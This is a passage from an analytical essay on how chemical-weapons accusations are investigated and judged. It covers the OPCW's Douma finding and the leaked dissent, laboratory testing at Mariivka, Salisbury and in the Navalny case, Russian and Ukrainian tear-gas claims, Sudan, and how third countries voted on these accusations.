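Each cylinder was about 1.4 metres long and had come with a steel frame carrying fins, wheels and lifting lugs. The team had already attributed attacks with similar devices to Syrian helicopters, at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018. The resemblance will persuade only readers who accept those findings.

The marks of impact are stronger evidence. The rooftop cylinder bore the grid pattern of a metal mesh that had covered the roof, its valve had snapped off, and the steel rods in the concrete had bent inwards. A video from soon after the attack showed a white coating on the cylinder, but photographs from the next day showed plain yellow paint. The team attributed the coating to frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly.

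A ballistics expert estimated that the crater on the roof fitted an impact at 55 metres per second, nose down. Without air resistance, an object reaches a speed *v* after falling a height *h*:

*h* = *v*² / 2*g* = 55² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 154 metres

The team's simulations, which included air resistance, gave a drop height of about 175 metres. The cylinder on the bed seems to have hit the bedroom roof almost flat, at 50 to 60 metres per second, which requires a drop of at least 140 metres. The only taller building close enough stood about 16 metres above that roof, and a cylinder dropped from there would reach only about 18 metres per second. Impact tests with a replica indicated that a cylinder at that speed would not have broken through the roof. The bedroom floor did not break, which limits the drop to about 1,000 metres.

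The team simulated almost 80,000 trajectories to find which kinds of fall would match the damage. Because every simulation assumed that the cylinders had fallen, even this many could show only that a drop from a helicopter could explain the scene. To rule out other explanations, the team had to rely on the damage, the impact tests, the chemistry and the difficulty of carrying a device weighing nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs at each of two sites under bombardment.

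### The deaths and the helicopters

The 2019 report had not linked the deaths to a specific chemical. The identification team gave anonymised accounts from 55 people, along with videos and medical information, to a toxicologist who was new to the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a sudden release of concentrated chlorine. The team conceded that none of the symptoms was unique to chlorine and that its conclusion depended on combining them with the other evidence.

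Two models of how the gas would have spread helped explain why so many people died in one place. In the models, chlorine sank through the hole in the roof and reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes. Escape from the third floor was almost certainly impossible after about 20 seconds. Because chlorine is heavier than air, Syrians had learned to climb higher during chemical attacks, so people who left the basement may have climbed towards the source. These models assume that the rooftop cylinder released its gas into the building, so they can test whether that account is coherent but cannot independently confirm it.

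The team compared witness statements with flight records to find out who had dropped the cylinders. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters took off from Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and at least five circled over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The base is 32 kilometres from Douma, about eight minutes' flight at top speed. The team checked six other bases within range and found none active at that hour.

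Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria. The team said it had no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force operated the helicopters over Douma at the time, which is weaker than identifying them as Syrian. It also cited unnamed sources saying that Syria had assigned seven Mi-8/17s to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, and based them at Dumayr. As Atieh pointed out, the team also had a call sign for the suspected helicopter but could not conclusively tie the call sign to a particular flight.

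### The 2023 finding

On 27 January 2023 the team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders. The one on the roof had killed 43 named people: 7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls. The other had leaked slowly and mildly affected people who arrived later.

The team defined "reasonable grounds" as a sufficient and reliable body of information, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. Atieh ridiculed the phrase as a basis for "flagrant injustice". That would be a good objection to a criminal conviction, but the team could not assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that Syria had broken the CWC. In the OPCW's (2023) announcement of the result, Director-General Fernando Arias said it was "up to the international community to take action".

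The team applied the same standard to every part of its conclusion, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The evidence that chlorine gas was present at both sites is very strong. The evidence that the cylinders fell from a helicopter is strong, although some details fit less well. The claim that the crew was Syrian depends more on unnamed sources and on ruling out alternatives.

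### The leaked engineering assessment

In May 2019, ten weeks after the Fact-Finding Mission's report, a group of academics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media posted an OPCW inspector's document on its website. The inspector had concluded that both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

He argued that a fall from at least 500 metres would have sent the rooftop cylinder right through the roof. Since it had stopped in the hole, he inferred that somebody had put it into an existing crater. The identification team replied in 2023 that he had given no reason for assuming 500 metres. His calculation showed only that the cylinder, if dropped, had fallen from a lower height. This reply is convincing as far as the calculation goes.

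The assumption had some basis, however. Russia maintained that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, and the identification team had suggested in an earlier report that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger by day. The team answered that the Douma flights took place after sunset and that the helicopter could easily have flown lower. Syria and Russia supplied no flight data that might have shown how high the helicopters flew.

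The inspector also thought the second cylinder could not have passed through the hole above the bedroom with its valve intact. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the undamaged device measured about 167.5 centimetres. The team answered the objection about size by replying that the impact had bent the fins and torn the tail, which shortened the device to roughly 150 centimetres, short enough to fit through the hole.

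The cylinder's final position on the bed is harder to explain. The hole was near the opposite corner of the room, and the cylinder had ended up pointing the other way. The team's experts said it could have turned in the air, bounced off the floor and landed on the bed. Damage to a wardrobe and a shower unit fits this explanation, but nobody reproduced the bounce in a test. Atieh added that glassware beside the bed was unbroken. The bounce is the weakest part of the reconstruction, but doubts about it do little to explain the chlorine in the room.

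### The toxicologists' early doubts

A second dispute concerns medical advice that the Fact-Finding Mission received in June 2018. According to minutes that WikiLeaks published in December 2019, toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. They doubted that heavy foaming at the mouth could have developed so soon, or that people would have collapsed together so close to cleaner air. Critics complain that the mission's final report left this consultation out.

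The 2023 report contains an answer to the medical argument. At low or moderate concentrations of chlorine, fluid takes three to four hours to appear in the lungs. Above 50 parts per million (ppm), breathing problems start abruptly, and above 400 ppm, people die within minutes. The team estimated the concentration in the building at 1,000 ppm or more. If that estimate is right, the speed of the deaths is no longer surprising, and the blocked stairwell explains why people did not get out. But without examinations of the bodies, the cause of death remains an inference. The answer also does not excuse leaving out the earlier advice. The mission could have reported the June opinion alongside later ones and explained why it preferred the later ones.

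### What the OPCW's inquiry settled

The leak led the OPCW to investigate its own staff. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) deals with two men, whom it calls Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators, supervised by the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, interviewed 29 people and examined emails.

Inspector A had written the engineering assessment. He had supported the Fact-Finding Mission from the command post in Damascus, taken measurements at one site and helped process the cylinders, but he was not a member of the mission. After the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, he recruited university professors to help with the calculations and gave them confidential files. He later obtained written permission to work with a university, but the inquiry found that he had misled the official who gave it.

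Inspector B was a member of the mission but never left the Damascus command post, because he lacked the training for field work. He raised concerns about the draft interim report and then agreed in writing to the published version. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Neither man had seen all the evidence behind the final report, which included the work of three independent experts the mission consulted in late 2018.

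The inquiry concluded that both men had breached confidentiality, but it could not establish that either had sent the assessment to the website. The men had refused to cooperate, so the account of their conduct comes from one side.

The inquiry gives good reasons to doubt that the assessment represented a suppressed official conclusion, but it does not address whether the engineering was right. An inspector with a minor role can still find a real mistake, and one who breaks the rules may do so because he sincerely thinks his employer is wrong. The OPCW did not give a technical answer until its identification team's report in January 2023, three years and eight months after the leak.

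### The remaining objections

Academics had criticized the investigation's methods before the leak. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission* objected that the mission had considered no competing explanation, had not explained why it held new interviews six months after the first ones, and had merged all the testimony into a single account. After the 2023 report, Piers Robinson (not the Robinson who wrote about yellow rain) published *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, which accused the OPCW of another attempt at a cover-up. The table compares objections from these critics and from Syria with the answers in the 2023 report.

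| Objection | Answer | How far it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators ignored the possibility of staging | The team tested several ways of staging the scene, including bleach, moved bodies and cylinders placed by hand | Met in 2023, but not by the 2019 report |
| The roof crater was an old shell hole, since its edge held traces of explosives (Atieh) | The damage did not match an explosion, and the cylinder showed signs of a hard impact | Largely met; traces of explosives are unsurprising in a heavily bombed town |
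| Victims would have run outside, not upstairs (Atieh) | People had learned to climb in a chemical attack, and shelling kept them indoors | Plausible, but hard to verify |
| Somebody disturbed the apartment block before inspectors came | The team compared dated photographs and judged the changes immaterial | Partly met; lost evidence is lost |
| Discrepancies between witnesses are hidden | The team mentioned "minor variances" and judged the accounts consistent overall | Not met; outsiders cannot compare the statements |
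| The calculations of the mission's three experts are secret | The team reviewed and summarised them | Not met; the full reports were still unpublished in 2023 |

Some of this secrecy was necessary. The team had reliable indications that people had threatened medical staff and rescuers who knew about the attack, and publishing detailed statements could have exposed them. The reason for giving engineering calculations the same protection is less clear.

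Syria's position also shifted in ways that helped the team's case. In a 2021 diplomatic note, Syria referred to the "two chlorine cylinders", and Russia had said in 2019 that it did not contest that they might have contained chlorine. Atieh cited a later OPCW examination that found the cylinder from the bedroom still 30% full of chlorine. He took this as evidence that it had not fallen from a great height, but a slow leak would also leave a cylinder partly full. By 2023 the main question was how the cylinders had arrived, and Syria had offered little evidence that anyone had carried them there.

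### Why the leak carried so much weight

Staff on large investigations often disagree, so one inspector's objection is only weak evidence that the majority is wrong. The objection looks like much stronger evidence when it leaks, because readers assume that the organisation hid it for a reason.

Readers in May 2019 could study the inspector's argument in some detail, but they had only a summary of the expert work that contradicted it. They could not easily discover that his conclusion about the roof depended on an unexplained height of 500 metres. The OPCW then announced an inquiry into the leak, and for years it said more publicly about the inspector's conduct than about his calculations. People who already suspected the OPCW of working for Western governments could take this as confirmation, and they had less reason to believe anything it published later. Four years after the leak, Atieh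 was still citing both inspectors as experts whom the investigators had ignored.

The OPCW could not have published the assessment as it stood, because it contained confidential material, came from unauthorised work and was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report. But the Fact-Finding Mission could have published its own experts' calculations, stated that some staff thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand, and explained why it disagreed. This would have done the mission little harm if its reasoning was sound, which is part of the case for requiring that dissent be published.

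Questioning the investigators in public might also have helped. At the Security Council in February 2023, France wanted Santiago Oñate-Laborde, who helped draft the report, to comment in detail on its technical contents, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023).

### Syria since Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help the OPCW find and destroy what remained of his chemical weapons programme. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors returned the following month. OPCW staff suspected that more than 100 sites might have been linked to the programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

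An incomplete declaration makes Assad's other denials less credible, but it is only indirect evidence about Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and a government could drop cylinders of it without a secret factory. Testimony from Douma matters more. In January 2025, two doctors and a nurse who had treated patients there told the news agency AFP that Assad's government had pressured them into giving investigators false testimony. Their account fits the identification team's warning about intimidation, and it weakens the argument that there was no chemical attack because local medical staff had denied one.

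New statements also need care, because Syria's present rulers fought Assad and have an interest in proving his guilt. Witnesses may now feel pressure to blame him instead. Flight logs from Dumayr, written orders and helicopter crews' accounts, checked against each other, would be much better evidence than an official admission. They could also help establish who flew the helicopters, which is the part of the 2023 finding that outsiders are least able to check.

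## Laboratory results that do not name the user

The OPCW team that blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack works only on Syria. Elsewhere, a government can request a technical assistance visit, in which experts identify the chemical but not who used it. The accuser and the accused then argue about what the result implies.

### How the OPCW tests a sample

A minor incident in the war in Ukraine illustrates the method. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at a drone about 30 metres from their position. It came down and burned, and the guards found two grenades beside the wreck. Investigators arrived the next day and filmed themselves with several cameras as they collected the grenades, the drone's remains and four samples of soil and plants.

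The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes the remaining steps. The visiting team checked that the Ukrainian seals were intact, sealed each item in a second package and shipped everything to the OPCW Laboratory. Chemists there opened the packages in front of Ukrainian observers, made solvent extracts and split each extract into two sets. The sets went to two designated laboratories, which worked independently.

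A laboratory earns designated status by passing the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples whose contents the organisers know. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't in a sample. The OPCW can also send blank samples, which are clean, and spiked samples, to which its chemists have added a known substance.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and custody records | Someone swaps or contaminates a sample after collection | Someone plants the material before collection |
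| Split samples at two laboratories | One laboratory makes a mistake or has dirty equipment | Contamination before the split |
| Blank samples | A laboratory reports a chemical that isn't there | A laboratory overlooks a chemical |
| Spiked samples | A laboratory overlooks a chemical | A laboratory reports a chemical that isn't there |
| Control samples from nearby ground | The chemical was already widespread in the area | Traces that reached the control by accident |

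At Mariivka the laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in one grenade and on the plants beside it. The other grenade had burned and contained mainly breakdown products of CS. Control plants collected 15 metres away were clean, but one laboratory found a very low level of CS in the control soil. It may have drifted there from the fire or been carried on a boot. That finding is a reason to give little weight to the faintest results, such as a trace on the drone's frame that only one laboratory found, but it barely weakens the result for the grenade.

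The experts also questioned evidence that helped their hosts. During an earlier visit, a witness showed them a photograph of a grenade and said he had taken the picture on 2 October 2024. The file name contained that date, but the team could not confirm it with certainty because they could not verify the file's metadata (OPCW, 2025).

The tests are far more reliable than those in the yellow rain case, but they can't show who brought the grenade to Mariivka. Suppose, with invented figures, that laboratories would find CS 95% of the time whether a Russian drone had carried the grenade or Ukrainians had planted a captured one, and 1% of the time if soldiers had mistaken ordinary smoke for gas. A positive result would then be 95 times as likely after a Russian attack as after a mistake, but equally likely after a Russian attack and a planted grenade, and even perfect tests could not distinguish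 between those two.

Interviews and phone records can also help. The OPCW team interviewed six people without Ukrainian officials in the room and checked the time stamps on their phone messages. Faking the incident would have required several people to tell matching stories and send matching messages within minutes, though all the witnesses served on the same side of the war.

### The Salisbury poisoning

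In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain asked the OPCW to check. The OPCW's team collected its own samples from the city and from the blood of the Skripals and a poisoned police officer, so the result did not depend on how Britain had handled its evidence. In April the OPCW confirmed the British identification and added that the chemical was very pure. It named the chemical only in a confidential report to member governments.

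After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, Britain argued that Russia had made Novichok nerve agents, had a record of killing opponents abroad and saw some defectors as legitimate targets. It concluded that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible, and treated the OPCW's laboratory result as support. Russia answered that the OPCW had confirmed only what the chemical was. A former Soviet chemist had published the formulas, and Russia said other countries could make the agent too.

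Russia was right about the limits of the test, but the result did rule out an overdose or food poisoning, and the agent's purity pointed to a skilled laboratory. How strongly the result implicated Russia depended on how many other governments had the agent and a reason to kill Skripal, which chemists could not determine. Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, overstated the evidence when he claimed government scientists had told him there was no doubt the agent came from Russia. The head of their laboratory later said it had not established where the agent was made.

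Russia also misrepresented the tests. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the Salisbury samples, and suggested that this pointed to Western countries. The OPCW replied that the substance was a precursor of BZ and came from a spiked control sample its own laboratory had prepared. Both designated laboratories had correctly reported the precursor. People who had seen only the public summary could not have known about the control, so a precaution against error gave them a reason to suspect a cover-up.

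The best evidence about the culprits came from the police. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men who had flown in from Moscow under false names. Cameras had recorded them near Skripal's house, and police had found traces of the nerve agent in their London hotel room. By then Dawn Sturgess had died after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle containing nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was the same chemical used against Skripal but could not tell whether it came from the same batch, partly because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to the weather.

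### Navalny in 2020 and 2024

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020, and an air ambulance took him to Berlin two days later. A German military laboratory found a Novichok-type agent, and French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the finding. An OPCW team then took its own samples of his blood and urine. The OPCW's designated laboratories found traces of a nerve agent similar in structure to the Novichoks on the CWC's lists, though not itself listed.

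Germany and France said they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian involvement, and Britain joined them in imposing sanctions. Russia objected that the Siberian doctors who first treated Navalny had found no such poison, that Germany would not share its data, and that there was no proof anyone had poisoned him in Russia. The last objection is weak because he collapsed before leaving Russia. The doctors' result would count for more if they had shown that their tests could detect such an unusual agent.

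Evidence beyond the chemistry strengthened the case against Russia. The Soviet Union had developed this kind of agent, and Navalny was travelling inside Russia when he fell ill. In December 2020 Bellingcat and its partners published phone and travel records indicating that Russian security officers had followed him for years. The OPCW had no mandate to assess any of this evidence.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. In 2025 his widow said that supporters had got samples out of Russia and that laboratories in two countries had examined them. Two years after his death, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a toxin known from South American frogs.

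An OPCW team took samples from Navalny in 2020, but none had done so for the later accusation that Russia poisoned him with epibatidine. Britain repeated that accusation in October 2026 in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, but cited no test by designated laboratories. It said Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine, which was more cautious than its wording about the earlier poisoning.

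If the identification is correct, it is strong evidence against the Russian state, since few others could have poisoned a prisoner in its custody. But outsiders can't check the identification without knowing who took the samples and who held them on the way to the laboratories. Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in March 2026 of unproven accusations involving improbable animal toxins, according to L'AntiDiplomatico's *Armi chimiche e propaganda anti-russa*. Calling a toxin improbable does not refute a laboratory result, but the five governments could answer him better by giving any remaining material to designated laboratories. At least the OPCW's Executive Council has unanimously backed a decision to strengthen the analysis of biological toxins, a decision Britain welcomed in November 2026.

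### Tear gas in Ukraine

The CWC lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping CS tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their shelters so that other weapons can hit them. Russia, in turn, accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. In May 2024 the OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. Ukraine then handed over samples during three technical assistance visits.

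| OPCW report | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | CS in grenade and soil samples from a trench |
| February 2025 | Mariivka, 2 October 2024; Illinka, 12 and 14 October 2024 | CS or related compounds in all four grenades |
| June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | CS or its breakdown products in both grenades |

Ukrainian investigators collected the samples themselves, two to seven days after the incidents in the October cases. The OPCW judged that their procedures met international standards and that they had maintained the chain of custody. Its reports referred only to "the opposing troops". According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the Secretariat explained that its mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from".

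Russia rejected the results but also used their limits in its defence. In September 2026 Tarabrin questioned the experts' honesty, complained of inconsistencies in their report and pointed out that the Secretariat had still not named a culprit (Balakirev, 2026, *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине*). The lack of a named culprit is not evidence in Russia's favour, because the Secretariat could not have named anyone.

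### Ukraine's own finding of blame

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine gave all OPCW members a 79-page report on the Illinka incident of 20 September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel which they say shows the grenade falling from a drone. They also say they traced the supply chain, and according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they concluded that a Russian state-owned plant mass-produces such grenades and sends them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front.

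The supply chain could be the more useful evidence, because markings on a grenade are hard to dispute if outsiders can compare them with others from the same factory. But it would not rule out a captured grenade. The video, if genuine, would link this grenade to a Russian drone. Tarabrin called the post a fabrication from a fake channel that no longer exists, and said nobody could confirm or refute the material, according to the state news agency TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*. These claims are inconsistent, because calling the post a fabrication means refuting it. The channel's disappearance still makes the original harder to trace.

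The Technical Secretariat had advised Ukraine and confirmed that the report's methodology met its standards. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, separates this endorsement from the blame, which is Ukraine's own conclusion. Readers can easily miss this distinction when the two appear together, as in the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which cited the Secretariat's approval of the methodology and added that "the conclusions are clear". Good procedures make the physical evidence more trustworthy, but Ukraine could follow them perfectly and still be wrong about who flew the drone.

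Ukraine also claims thousands of other attacks. It had counted about 4,600 by November 2024, and UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026) gave the total as 14,189 since February 2023, with 3,664 soldiers seeking medical care. The three OPCW reports cover five incidents, or about one in 2,800 of that total. Most of the others would be hard to check now. A Ukrainian officer told the Kyiv Independent that in one month of 2024 his service had identified the chemical in only 15 of 323 recorded cases, because it lacked sophisticated detectors. Ukraine (2026) also told the OPCW that drones deliver small amounts in confined places, which makes it hard to collect evidence in time. The five tested cases are therefore much better evidence of repeated use than of the total.

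The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that on 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Britain asked the OPCW for an independent identification even though it already considered Russia guilty. In July, Ukraine (2025) had cited the OPCW Conference's 2018 decision, in which members agreed that those behind any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified. The OPCW has so far applied that principle only in Syria.

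### Two mirrored accusations

Russia and Ukraine make similar charges against each other. The Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) claimed in a briefing that Ukrainian forces had used American-made CS grenades on 28 December 2023, and that Russian specialists had found a substance similar to BZ. Each country also accuses the other of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian troops used it routinely, according to a news digest by the Indian research institute IDSA (2025).

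Russia and Ukraine have even used the same procedure. In July 2025, the month Ukraine asked for an investigation, Russia invited OPCW experts under paragraph 38(e) of Article VIII, the provision Ukraine had used for its own visits. Sputnik's *Ukraine Using and Mass Producing Chemical Weapons* (2025) quotes the request. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank highly critical of Moscow, Russia has also alleged that chemical weapons were found at a place called Illinka, the name of the village in Ukraine's main case.

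The Russian and Ukrainian governments' statements alone give a reader almost no basis for deciding which to believe. Each side offers samples from ground it controls and witnesses from its own forces, and each suspects the other of faking evidence. A government would make these claims whether it was guilty or innocent. Both armies may also have used banned chemicals, so proof against one would neither clear the other nor excuse any violation it committed.

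An outsider can get further by comparing what each government has let others examine.

| What to check | Ukraine's charge | Russia's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Have OPCW experts handled the evidence? | Yes, on three visits | The request for a visit was still open in September 2026 |
| Who tested the samples? | Designated laboratories found CS in samples from five incidents | Russian specialists |
| What can outsiders read? | Detailed OPCW reports, which Ukraine asked to have published, and its own 79-page report | Russian submissions to the OPCW; Russia says it will publish some investigations later |
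| Is there a published OPCW result for chloropicrin? | None in the three visit reports | None |

Russia denies hiding its evidence. In Kommersant's *Россия призвала к разработке конвенции против химического терроризма* (2026), Tarabrin says that Russia regularly gives its test results to the OPCW and that anyone may consult them. But readers of those results must still trust Russia's account of where the samples came from. Seals, original video files and private interviews helped to check sample origins in Ukraine.

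The lack of an OPCW visit to Russia is harder to interpret. In October 2025 Russia was still consulting the Secretariat about a visit and predicted that opponents would try to stop it, according to TASS's *Moscow foresees attempts to disrupt OPCW visit to Russia* (2025). Russia has a legitimate complaint if it has offered the access that Ukraine gave and the Secretariat has stalled, but the delay counts against Russia if it has refused the usual terms. Seeing the correspondence about the terms would help outsiders decide which is the case.

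The charge that Russian forces have repeatedly used CS is well supported by public evidence, although the OPCW has not made that finding itself. The evidence on chloropicrin is weaker, both for and against its use. In the Mariivka case, the laboratories looked for every chemical on the CWC's lists, including chloropicrin, and did not report finding it. That result is little evidence about other attacks, and because chloropicrin evaporates easily, it could have been used at Mariivka without being detected.

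### Sudan

The accusation against Sudan is at a much earlier stage. In 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau then put questions to Sudan under Article IX of the CWC, and that Sudan promised to investigate. In November 2026 Britain was still asking Sudan to finish the investigation. Britain also mentioned reports of more systematic use but added "if substantiated", an appropriate condition because nobody has yet proved the suspicion in public.

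Sudan is investigating itself, whereas Ukraine investigated an attack on its own troops. An admission would be strong evidence because a guilty government has strong reasons to avoid one. A finding of innocence would persuade few people unless Sudan let OPCW experts visit the sites and take their own samples.

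## How third countries judge accusations

When a laboratory identifies a chemical but not who used it, third countries, which are neither accuser nor accused, have to decide whom to believe. Their votes can start an investigation or strip a state of its rights, and both sides cite the totals as proof of world opinion. But a government may abstain on a charge it believes or on one it considers absurd, so the totals reveal little about what governments believe unless their reasons are also known.

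### Ten abstentions in the Security Council

In November 2022 all ten elected members of the UN Security Council abstained on Russia's proposal for an inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine. Nine of them explained their abstentions straight after the vote, in speeches included in the Council's verbatim record. Gabon, the tenth, did not speak that day, but six days earlier it had called for an independent inquiry, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. The last column of the table gives each country's votes on two OPCW decisions against Syria. The 2018 decision let investigators name the users of chemical weapons there, and the 2021 decision suspended some of Syria's rights as a member.

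| Member | View of Russia's evidence | Concern about procedure | Votes on Syria, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Unsubstantiated | Politicised use of the treaty | For, for |
| Ireland | Not credible | Misuse of the treaty and the Council | For, for |
| Norway | No evidence; the documents suggested peaceful work | A bad precedent for later, honest complaints | For, for |
| Ghana | No compelling case so far | Competent institutions should assess the matter further | For, for |
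| Mexico | Not credible enough to start an inquiry | Only 28 days to report, and Russia judging its own case | For, abstained |
| Brazil | Conditions for an inquiry not met "at the moment" | The treaty needs a verification protocol | Abstained, for |
| United Arab Emirates | None given | No broad agreement on how to use Article VI | For, abstained |
| Kenya | None given | All sides must trust the investigators | Abstained, abstained |
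| India | None given | States should consult under the treaty and negotiate a protocol | Against, abstained |
| Gabon | None given | The inquiry should be independent | None recorded |

Six of the nine speakers said that Russia's evidence fell short, but some rejected the accusation more firmly than others. Ireland said the complaint had "no validity", while Ghana said that nobody could reach a conclusive view of Ukraine's biological programmes without further assessment. Both could have abstained even if Ireland had put the chance that Russia was right at 1% and Ghana had put it at 20%.

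India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates did not comment on the evidence and spoke mainly about the treaty and its procedures. No speaker said their government wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers, but a government that wanted to would probably talk about procedure rather than the evidence.

An earlier vote helps to test for that motive. On 30 September the Council voted on an American and Albanian text condemning Russia's referendums in occupied parts of Ukraine. Ghana, Kenya, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates voted for it, so they were willing to oppose Russia when the main facts were not in doubt. Brazil, Gabon and India abstained both times, and a wish to avoid taking sides more plausibly explains their votes.

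The November vote also counts against Russia's explanation. Its delegate had suggested beforehand that governments unafraid of angering Washington would support his draft. Brazil, Gabon and India had declined to support an American text five weeks earlier, but they did not support the Russian draft either.

Lentzos and Francese (2023), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, write that the ten abstentions could have meant support for Russia, indecision, lack of engagement, or a coordinated protest against Russia's manoeuvres. Francese is an Italian diplomat who helped run the treaty's review conference that winter. Protest fits the speeches of Albania, Ireland and Norway well, but it fits much less well for Ghana and Kenya, which had signalled that they were open to an investigation. Two days earlier, Kenya had proposed a UN fact-finding mission for another Russian complaint, about a drone attack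 on ships in the Black Sea. Albania welcomed that all ten elected members had taken the same position. If they coordinated it beforehand, their votes were not ten independent judgements of the evidence.

### Roll calls on Syria

The two OPCW decisions on Syria offer a larger sample. Delegates voted aloud, and the official reports list how each country voted. Before the 2021 decision, the OPCW's new investigators had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and Syria had missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind some of those attacks. The Conference then suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for the Executive Council. This was the first time members had used Article XII of the CWC, which provides for measures against a state that does not comply.

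Governments voted on several related questions in those years, and the totals varied a good deal by question. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), its report on the 2021 session (OPCW 2021), CBW Events and McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an agenda for the special session, June 2018 | 98 | 9 | Not listed |
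| Let the Technical Secretariat identify users in Syria, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| Approve the UN General Assembly's yearly text on the CWC in committee, November 2018 | 148 | 7 | 23 |
| Set up a working group to review the plans for attribution, as China and Russia wanted, November 2018 | 30 | 82 | 31 |
| Adopt an OPCW budget that included money for attribution, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 18 |
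| Suspend some of Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 |

In June 2018 only nine states opposed the agenda, but 24 opposed giving the Secretariat the power to identify users. Belarus, Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan voted for the agenda but against the new power. A government that refuses to discuss an accusation may be protecting the accused, while one that discusses it and then votes against a new institution may object mainly to the institution. The budget vote is a poorer guide to states' motives, because some opposed the budget over unrelated spending.

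In the 2021 vote on suspending Syria's rights, all 30 members of NATO voted in favor, and all six members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, which Russia leads, voted against. We can learn little about the evidence from these votes, since the allies on each side would probably have voted the same way had it been somewhat stronger or weaker. Among states outside both alliances and the European Union, and excluding Syria itself, 51 voted for the suspension, 8 voted against and 34 abstained. The 51 include close American partners such as Japan and Australia, but also Botswana, Brazil, Ghana, Senegal and Zambia.

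In the Security Council an abstention does as much to stop a resolution as a vote against, but at the OPCW only votes for and against count towards the two-thirds majority. The suspension therefore passed with 87 of 102 votes, or 85%. If 29 of the 34 abstainers had voted against it, the 87 would have fallen just short of two thirds:

87 / (102 + 29) = 66.4%

Together, the abstainers could have saved Syria's voting rights by voting against the text. Each may have expected it to pass anyway, but the result makes it hard to believe that they privately sided with Syria.

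In *Sanctioning Syria* (The Trench, 2021), Zanders traced how states' positions changed between the 2018 vote on attribution and the 2021 vote on the suspension. Eight states, including India, South Africa and Viet Nam, went from voting against to abstaining. Botswana and the Philippines went from against to for. Seven states, including Argentina and Brazil, went from abstaining to voting for. Six, among them Mexico, Nigeria and Tunisia, went from voting for to abstaining. None went from for to against.

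Investigators had published two reports blaming Syria in the meantime, so these shifts are what one would expect if the evidence had persuaded some governments. But the question had also changed. A government could have opposed creating the investigating team in 2018 and accepted three years later that it had lost that argument. Zanders says that one cannot tell from the figures why states changed their positions.

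Zanders also writes that a majority in every regional group considered Syria to be in breach, which is an overstatement. Of the OPCW's 52 African members, only 11 voted for the suspension, while one voted against, 16 abstained and 24 did not vote. The 11 were a majority only of the African members that voted for or against.

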